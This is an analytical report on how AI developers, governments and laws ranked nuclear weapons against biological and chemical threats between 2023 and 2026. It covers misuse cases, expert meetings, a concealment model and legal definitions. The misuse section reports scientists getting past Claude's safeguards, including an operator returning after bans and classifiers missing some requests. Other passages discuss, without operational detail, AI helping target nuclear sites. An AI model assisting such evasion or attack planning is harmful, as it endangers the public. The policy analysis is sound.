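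*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a public test that gives models 151 invented policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. How often the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which country they were advising and, for some models, on how the researchers framed the question. The results are relevant to the danger of governments relying on AI in a nuclear crisis, but the benchmark does not measure whether AI could help someone obtain a weapon.

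### Reported misuse

Records of actual misuse can supplement tests of what people could do with AI by showing what they try to do. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

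In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a service that gave scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent sensitive questions to other companies' models.

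Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards kept the scientist from using its stronger models for this, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had mainly provided clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's full grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

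The evidence that anyone was making a weapon is weak. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and all of the research could have had peaceful uses. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

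The word "blocked" in Volz's headline is also too strong for some of the cases. Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the smallpox-related application, and the venom and toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new or ambiguous research.

These cases therefore do little to support the common fear that AI will let a novice make a biological weapon. They are better evidence that scientists with laboratories and government support find AI useful. Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

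Anthropic's report contains no comparable chemical or nuclear case, and none appears to be public elsewhere. The help with chemical weapons that Axios reported occurred in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic has cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, so some chemical misuse would not be surprising.

The clearest example of weapon-making in the September report involves conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to ask what went wrong. Anthropic could be much surer of the group's purpose than in the biological cases, because missile guidance software has fewer peaceful uses than virus research.

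Anthropic has run a nuclear classifier on some of its traffic since 2025, so the lack of public nuclear cases is slight evidence that few people have tried to use Claude for nuclear weapons. But a company that found a serious nuclear case might tell the government without publishing it. The classifier could also miss a careful user or someone using another company's model.

### Why biology has more tests

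Biology gets more tests than nuclear weapons partly because researchers can study it without state secrets. But they can also study chemistry without state secrets, and it gets few tests, so developers' view of the danger must also matter. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it focused on chemical and biological threats because they had "the lowest barriers to entry" of any catastrophic risk.

Choosing what to test based on that view can leave other risks undetected. If Amazon had tested only the threat that most assessments rank first, it would have found no material uplift and might have missed the radiological problem.

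A reassuring test result should lower concern more if the test was likely to find a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model gives dangerous nuclear help, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If a thorough test that would detect such help 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test could use only unclassified information and would detect the help just 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. If there is no test, or its results stay secret, the public has no reason to change its 20% estimate.

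The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop nuclear security tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Such tests could improve the evidence on theft and sabotage, but it would still be largely up to governments to assess whether AI can help with weapon design.

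## Do the reasons for ranking nuclear threats lower hold up?

Assessors give six main reasons for ranking nuclear weapons below biological ones as an AI risk. The strongest is that fissile material is scarce and well guarded, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will give terrorists a nuclear bomb. It is less reassuring about governments, which can produce their own material, and barely applies to attacks on nuclear facilities. The argument from secrecy is weaker than it looks. Two of the six explain only why the public knows so little.

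### What each reason supports

The reasons often appear together, but they support different conclusions.

| Reason | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Fissile material is scarce and guarded | AI adds less to the nuclear threat |
| Key knowledge is classified | AI adds less, if models lack that knowledge |
| A pathogen can spread and a bomb cannot | A biological attack could be more severe |
| AI tools are more mature in biology and chemistry | The nuclear risk will come later |
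| Nobody can fully test nuclear risk in public | There is little public evidence either way |
| Another agency is responsible | The body giving this reason may not have studied the risk |

Someone could accept the last two reasons and still think AI adds more to the nuclear threat than to the biological one. The argument that AI adds less to the nuclear threat, and will continue to, depends mostly on materials and secrecy.

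### Could AI help terrorists steal the material?

In July and October 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists. In the Vienna Center's report on the meetings, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) say they think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group outside government, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. The group would lack the nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, which funded the meetings, calls access to this material the "principal bottleneck".

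If so, AI could matter a great deal by helping someone steal it. The specialists divided an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution, and they expected AI to help most with the first two. Regulators and operators publish a lot about civilian nuclear sites, for example in licence applications and environmental reviews. Few attackers could have made good use of so much technical material unaided, but a model can read it all quickly and draw conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people once had to request many of these documents and go through them by hand, so openness carried less risk than it does now.

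AI would help less with the theft itself. Lackner and Kara write that attackers would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous sites, which have armed guards and fortified barriers. They would have to get past several independent layers of protection, and operators protect the most sensitive material most heavily. Some of the specialists also doubted that the latest models offered anything new, because older software could already search large amounts of data.

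This mostly supports the low ranking, with one qualification. The specialists thought AI was more likely to help an attacker find a weak target than to make a new kind of attack possible. If they are right, good security at most sites is less reassuring, because a thief needs only one badly protected site.

The meetings produced expert opinion rather than test results, and the forum calls its findings preliminary. Amazon's trial is the closest thing to a test, and it found no material uplift in its nuclear smuggling task.

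Lackner and Kara conclude that the work of reducing these risks will fall disproportionately on the people who protect nuclear sites. This conclusion is convenient for the AI companies behind the forum, but there is a good argument for it. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an openly released model, so the sites have to be ready for attackers who have an unrestricted one.

### Attacks on nuclear facilities

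Someone can sabotage a nuclear power plant without obtaining fissile material. Lackner and Kara treat sabotage and theft as the two main dangers, and cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example of what a large release of radiation can do. The effects there are still significant nearly 40 years later.

People who rank nuclear risks low can also answer that sabotage would spread radiation without a nuclear explosion, so it belongs with radiological attacks and would probably kill far fewer people than a bomb in a city or a severe pandemic. Power plants are also well protected. The Frontier Model Forum argues that physical barriers and mature security systems "substantially mitigate" the risks AI poses to nuclear sites. It does not see the same advantage in biology or cybersecurity.

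This judgement is most likely to be out of date on hacking. The specialists had already noted that models could write code for attacks on a site's computers, including attacks that supported a physical break-in. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that in April 2026, six months after the second meeting, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Nuclear operators can reply that they keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks. That makes remote sabotage much harder, but it doesn't protect the other computers that an intruder might use to learn about the site.

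### Governments can make their own material

A terrorist group would have to steal or buy fissile material, but a government with enough money and time can build the facilities to produce it, though it risks getting caught. The assessments that rank nuclear weapons low because fissile material is hard to get rarely make this distinction.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. It reports interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. Several were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could together make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. Enrichment makes natural uranium usable in a weapon.

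Part of this problem predates AI. Enrichment has become cheaper and uses less energy, which also makes it easier to hide, and a weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity than a civilian power industry. The interviewees feared that AI would add to the problem by helping researchers acquire tacit knowledge and avoid dead ends. But they also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise, which involves much more than enrichment.

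The study usefully identifies a route that other assessments leave out, but it can't show how likely that route is, because Shaw and colleagues reported a range of views without a consensus and estimated no probabilities. They asked about several technologies in combination, so AI's share of the danger is unclear. They also say that they did not focus on help for low-capability groups. Their findings therefore do not contradict the view that AI gives a terrorist little help towards a bomb.

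A good reply to the concern about governments is that most of those able to build a bomb have chosen not to. About ten technologically advanced countries know how to produce fissile material but have no nuclear weapons, according to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. If these countries have abstained for political reasons, better technical advice changes little. Allison and Herzog respond that AI could matter more for countries whose leaders have ruled out a bomb because it looked too complicated.

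### Could AI help hide a weapons programme?

Governments trying to build a bomb in secret also have to avoid discovery. Producing fissile material usually requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, so inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on that stage. In a September 2025 paper in the journal Risk Analysis, Allison and Herzog ask what would happen if AI improved methods of hiding nuclear programmes faster than methods of finding them.

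One mathematical model gives one score to technology that helps a government build and conceal a nuclear programme, including AI and 3D printing, and another to technology that helps outsiders detect it, such as satellites and inspection tools. In 2025, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, because most experts think detection is well ahead.

The concealment score then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in two small steps, to 59, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap between the two scores. It is about 50% when they are equal and never falls below 10%.

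Allison and Herzog assume that secret attempts begin at a rate of 5% a year, or about one every 20 years. In a second version, the rate can rise to four times that once concealment is far ahead of detection, because more governments are tempted to try. A third version adds large, early investment in detection, which raises the detection score to 82. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

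| Scenario | Assumed doubling time for concealment technology | Fixed rate of attempts | Rate rises as hiding gets easier | Rate can rise, with large investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

These results follow from assumed growth rates, and Allison and Herzog say the index behind them is "not intended as a predictive tool". The seven-month figure comes from how quickly some general AI capabilities have been doubling. The paper has no measurement showing that the ability to hide a weapons programme grows as fast.

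The 76% figure depends even more on the assumption that governments will make more attempts. With attempts fixed at 5% a year and at least a 10% chance of detection, the model's result cannot exceed about 36%, however capable AI becomes. The rest of the increase comes from governments being tempted to make more attempts, and the numbers used for this are, in the paper's words, "based on plausibility rather than precedent".

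The conclusion that detection cannot keep up with transformative AI also follows largely from the assumed numbers. In that scenario, concealment approaches 120 within about three years, while detection stops at 82 even with the large investment. Someone who expected AI to help inspectors as much as it helps the governments they inspect would choose different numbers and reach a different conclusion.

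At least one of the paper's statements about its own model looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. But in their equations that number is proportional to the chance of avoiding detection at this minimum, which would fall only from 90% to 85%. The expected number should therefore fall by about 6%.

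The model still shows which assumptions matter. Even in the slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after just over six years, unless governments invest in detection early. But an undetected attempt may not produce a bomb, and a country that builds one may never use it, so the percentages can't be compared directly with estimates of the chance of a biological attack.

There are two main reasons to be less worried than the model implies. The first is that AI already helps people detect nuclear weapons work. It analyses satellite images, searches trade data for suspicious purchases and helps the organisation that monitors nuclear tests tell explosions from earthquakes. Montgomery gives the second, arguing that governments may struggle to absorb new technology into a weapons programme, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already in wide use,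 so most countries will have people who know how to work with it, and that inspection agencies can take years to adopt a promising tool. Neither side has much direct evidence, because any programme that stayed hidden would be missing from the historical record.

### Does secrecy keep the knowledge out of reach?

OpenAI's second argument for ranking nuclear threats lower was that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified. The US government's Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s casts some doubt on how much protection this secrecy gives. The experiment was named for whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

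In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent PhDs to design one using only unclassified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. They could use published research and get unclassified help with computing. By April 1967 they had a design they believed would work without a test explosion. One of the physicists later recalled a senior weapons designer, James Frank, saying it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

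Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that people read too much into this story. Government censors removed nearly all of the laboratory's evaluation before releasing the report. The remaining fragments show that reviewers with access to classified computer programs got figures that differed from the physicists' and thought the physicists were too confident. Frank made his remark decades later, from memory, and Wellerstein suspects that the explosion would have been much smaller, if there had been one at all.

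Records released since then slightly strengthen the physicists' case. The National Security Archive found that Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded, and that a State Department notice described the design as "workable". But the notice was an invitation to a briefing, and the technical evaluation is still secret.

Wellerstein also makes the more basic point that someone with a design would still have to produce the fissile material, make the other parts and put everything together without being killed. The laboratory estimated that the design took about three person-years of work, whereas producing the plutonium would have required facilities costing around $60 million in the money of the time, several hundred staff and about $10 million a year in running costs.

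The experiment therefore weakens the argument from secrecy but strengthens the one from materials. If three physicists could get this far in the 1960s with a library and some computing time, a lack of design knowledge probably wasn't what mainly kept most countries from having the bomb. AI that supplied the same knowledge today would remove one of the smaller obstacles.

AI could still increase the number of people able to do the work. When Frank was asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of US physicists with PhDs. A capable model might help less able physicists make up some of the difference. One of the three, Robert Selden, later said a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". AI might provide the technical knowledge, but not most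 of the resources.

Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from public sources whether a design is right. The laboratory made its supervisors communicate with the physicists only in writing, so that a supervisor's facial expression could not give anything away. According to Wellerstein, the United States and the Soviet Union became confident in their designs through thousands of test explosions. A model trained on public information has no access to those results, so it could sound certain about a design that would fail. This limitation matters less to a terrorist group, which might be satisfied with a small or unreliable explosion, than to a government that wants a dependable arsenal.

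Allison and Herzog think secrecy will become less of a barrier. Companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers will pay for it, and some of those skills also apply to weapons. A model could therefore get better at nuclear engineering even if no customer asked for it and its developer kept nuclear secrets out of the training data.

### Severity, timing and responsibility

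That last point also affects the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 argument that AI is more mature in biology and chemistry. Assessors who still rely on that argument need to check it against current models. The argument about materials does not become outdated in the same way.

The argument that a pathogen can spread and a bomb cannot leaves out nuclear retaliation. People who rank biological threats first can answer that they are mainly assessing terrorists, who would have one bomb at most. They can add that a government is unlikely to launch a nuclear war over an attack by a group with no country, but that depends on investigators identifying the attackers. Shaw and colleagues warn that if AI makes enrichment easier, the material in a bomb could become harder to trace to its source, and a government might then blame the wrong country.

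Only part of the subject is difficult to test publicly. Lackner and Kara suggest that AI researchers may have discussed nuclear weapons less because progress seemed to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets. The 2025 meetings left out weapon design, which avoided much of that problem.

An AI company or a civilian agency can reasonably leave nuclear risk to a body that knows more about it, provided that body is doing the work. Lackner and Kara found little contact between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, and few people who were expert in both fields. Herzog and colleagues describe an attempt to change this at a meeting in California in April 2026, where the more than 100 experts included people from AI companies and national laboratories.

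International progress has been uneven. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. But Herzog and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, removed specific language about AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft. The responsible US agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), tests some models, but in secret.

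## How did the rankings change between 2023 and 2026?

Nuclear weapons changed places several times in AI risk assessments between 2023 and 2026, although fissile material was about as hard to get at the end of that period as at the start. Some early documents put them in the same category as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In 2025 they dropped below biological and chemical weapons, and by 2026 they were back in some company documents because new laws named them. No assessor appears to have published a finding that AI's contribution to the nuclear threat had shrunk. Concern about biological weapons grew over the same period as models improved.

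### The assessments in order

| Date | Assessment | Weapons covered | Order of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK government discussion paper | Biological, chemical | Implied: these two first |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | All four | One category, with extra concern about biological and chemical |
| January 2024 | RAND's attack-planning experiment | Biological | None |
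| April 2024 | US Homeland Security report | Mainly chemical and biological | Implied: these two first |
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | Biological | None; the other three unassessed |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Biological | Implied: biological first |
| October 2024 | US National Security Memorandum | All four | Mixed: most measures on chemistry and biology, earliest deadline on nuclear |
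| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | All four | Stated: biological and chemical above nuclear and radiological |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework | All four | Implied by category: biological and chemical above nuclear and radiological |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's article on biological risk | Biological | Stated: biological first |
| September 2025 | Bajema and Zarka | Nuclear, biological, chemical | Stated: AI changes biological and chemical weapons more than nuclear |
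| September 2025 | China's second framework | Nuclear, biological, chemical | None |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Biological, chemical | Implied: these two first |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Biological, chemical | Implied: these two first |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | All four | None |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | All four | Nearly stated: biological and chemical first |
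| 2026 | Amazon's trial | All four | By test result: only radiological showed material uplift |

The table roughly fits a simple sequence, though the documents support some parts of it better than others. Assessors named the four threats together in 2023. In 2024 they publicly studied biological and chemical threats and left nuclear weapons to classified work. They put the lower rank of nuclear threats in writing in 2025, and by 2026 the law required developers to address all four.

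Biology already stood out in 2023. British officials discussed only biological and chemical weapons in detail, and the Bletchley Declaration singled out biotechnology. The documents that grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together were mainly American, and even those gave biology extra attention.

The division of labour in 2024 was also mainly American. The interim International AI Safety Report left out nuclear weapons for a different reason, a lack of scientific work. Testing of AI models for nuclear risks probably increased that year, when NNSA began testing Anthropic's models, but the public saw none of the results.

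The International AI Safety Report ranked nuclear weapons lower in January 2025, and OpenAI moved them down in April. Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards in May, so those safeguards cannot have prompted the two earlier decisions, although some of the same biological test results may have influenced all three.

In 2026, Anthropic reduced the types of weapon its thresholds covered from four to two. Two months later, Google DeepMind's framework, which originally covered one type, covered all four. Public testing still focused mostly on biological threats, with Amazon's trial as the main exception.

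### How the law defines the risk

Laws and official codes usually put the four weapons in one definition. The earliest of the main texts is the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order President Biden issued in October. The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) in July. GPAI means general-purpose AI, and companies can sign the Code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The other two texts are state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

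| Text | Help with any of the four weapons that counts | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" one | A "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| EU Code | "Enabling" attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact" | A "significant impact" on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health or safety |
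| California | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California |

None of these definitions ranks the weapons. Legislators can easily add "nuclear" to a list, and leaving it out could suggest that help with a nuclear weapon was acceptable. The grouping is therefore poor evidence that legislators considered the four risks equal.

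### The US executive order and its revocation

The White House grouped the four types of weapons together in its definition, but it told agencies to reduce the risk of AI helping with any of them, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". That explains why some accounts of the President's request to Homeland Security mentioned all four types and another mentioned only biological weapons.

The reporting rules were also stricter for biology. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. The order did not require this for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies also had to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit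 was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. This limit was probably lower partly because specialised biological models tend to be smaller, but the White House set no special limit for chemistry or nuclear engineering.

The order directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also required a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, but the same part of the order required no equivalent nuclear study.

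Officials wrote the White House's National Security Memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to carry out an instruction in the order that grouped the four weapons. The memorandum divided the work on those weapons.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The document he used, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked many of Biden's orders at once, so the revocation is not a sign of a new view about weapons. In June 2026, Trump issued his own order on advanced AI, which set up voluntary oversight of the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service describes that oversight as part of the order's cybersecurity provisions.

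### The EU Code

The European definition is the broadest of the four. It includes accidents as well as attacks, and covers "related weapons or materials" at every stage from design to use. It would include theft of fissile material and, most likely, sabotage of a nuclear plant. Nuclear security specialists emphasise these dangers, but most developers' capability thresholds do not describe them.

The Code also covers the risks that AI could give more people access to weapons and that it could make attacks more harmful. The International AI Safety Report's nuclear ranking was only about access, so a company that relied on it would still have to consider whether AI could make attacks more harmful.

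Companies that sign the Code could use it to produce a ranking. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four specified risks, including CBRN, and estimate how likely and how severe each is. The European Commission lists features that make a risk more serious, such as spreading quickly, setting off other disasters and being hard to reverse. A pandemic and a nuclear explosion would both have most of these. Another feature is that the risk grows as models become more capable, which may be less true of nuclear weapons.

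The Commission also wants companies to consider the number and motives of potential attackers. Bajema and Zarka accuse writers on biological weapons of neglecting both. But the Code treats CBRN as one risk, so a company can assess it without comparing the four types of weapon. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and often publish only summaries, so the office may know more than the public about how companies test AI models for nuclear risks.

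When officials explained the rules, they returned to the usual order, with biological and chemical threats ahead of nuclear ones. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, mentions the danger of "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" but gives no nuclear example.

### California and New York

The California Legislature did something similar. Its law's definition of catastrophic risk includes all four types of weapon, but the opening findings, which explain why the law is necessary, mention only hacking, "biological attacks" and loss of control.

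The law drew on recommendations from an expert group, which a California State Senate press release quotes. In 2025 the group wrote that evidence of AI contributing to CBRN weapons risks for novices "has grown", citing companies' own reports, which were mostly about biology. Because "CBRN" covers all four kinds of weapons, the sentence can mislead readers into thinking that the nuclear evidence had grown too.

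Two exclusions in the Californian law affect nuclear risk in particular. The first covers information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a published account of how a bomb works would be excluded. One that combines scattered documents about a nuclear site into a plan of attack might not be, because no single document contains the plan. The second exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, which appears to exempt the use of AI in US nuclear command.

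The law's threshold for harm counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although OpenAI describes it only as more than 50 deaths. The difference matters most for chemical and radiological weapons, which could injure far more people than they kill.

California law requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. The law does not explicitly require a separate test or threshold for each type of weapon, and developers may remove details to protect national security. A company can therefore name nuclear weapons in its framework without publishing any nuclear results.

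New York took its definition from California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then agreed with the bill's sponsor on a compromise that replaced much of the text. The bill had set its threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the final version, legislators lowered the threshold to match California's, and there is no sign that they thought the weapons had become more dangerous.

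The Assembly's version of the amendments repeats California's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks but drops the examples, including biological attacks, so New York's text doesn't even imply a ranking of these threats. AI Law Wiki dates the signing to 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

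### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is closer to the assessments than to the laws. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies to monitor their models for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The examples don't include nuclear or radiological threats.

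This implies a higher priority for biology and chemistry but does not rank either of them above the other. The three examples match the list of national security risks that Commerce's testing centre uses, and whoever drafted the accord may have borrowed that list.

### What drove the changes

The best explanation for the growing concern about biological weapons is that models got better results in biology. RAND found no significant benefit from 2023 chatbots, whereas Anthropic found a large one in its trials of Claude 4 models. Without such results, developers would have had little reason to add costly safeguards.

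The biological results do not explain why biology originally ranked first. The White House was already giving it priority in October 2023, the same month that British officials wrote that no study had properly tested whether AI helped more than a web search. The early ranking must have come from older beliefs about pandemics and about how easy the materials are to get. The results also do not explain why nuclear threats ranked lower, because a model can get better at virology without getting worse at nuclear engineering.

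A reassuring result on biological risk has also had little visible effect on the rankings. OpenAI still rated its later models High in biology after Active Site's laboratory trial. The company can reasonably defend this because the trial used older models. But it means that worrying evidence about a new model can raise a ranking quickly, while reassuring evidence from an older one does little to lower it.

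Nuclear information was just as secret in 2023 as in 2025, so secrecy alone cannot explain a change in the rankings between those years, though it explains much of what the public could see. Secrecy began to affect OpenAI's ranking only once the company required a risk to be measurable.

Legal wording has had its clearest effect at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their compliance documents cover all four types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while their voluntary thresholds cover only two. OpenAI defines CBRN risk in almost the same words as the EU Code. The law changed the risk categories the companies list, but published results show no change in their tests.

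New York's legislators copied California's text, but it is harder to establish whether developers copied one another. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Department of Homeland Security found in April 2024 that developers tested for these risks in varied and inconsistent ways. Many developers have since adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and all of these frameworks mention biology. California's law also encourages some copying by requiring developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

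Similar reasoning does not prove copying, however. OpenAI and the International AI Safety Report both cite the difficulty of getting nuclear materials, but any nuclear specialist would make the same point. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI when it dropped its nuclear threshold ten months after OpenAI moved nuclear threats to a lower category, but Google DeepMind then published a framework that did the opposite.

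### New judgements and changes of scope

Only a few of these changes were clearly new judgements about danger. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report stated that nuclear and radiological risks were lower, which was a first judgement rather than a revised one. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4. OpenAI made similar judgements about biology when it rated its models High.

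Most of the other changes look like changes of scope. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report left out the nuclear comparison without arguing against it. Google DeepMind widened its framework but did not say that nuclear weapons had become more dangerous. The laws and OpenAI's compliance document grouped all four types of weapon together, again without any new finding about them.

OpenAI's April 2025 move was also mostly a change of scope, because it resulted more from the new measurability rule than from any new finding.

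Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026 without giving a reason, which makes this change the hardest to classify. The company may have concluded that AI is unlikely to cause a nuclear catastrophe, which would be a new judgement and one of the most important of the period. Or it may have decided to leave the subject to NNSA, which would be a change of scope.
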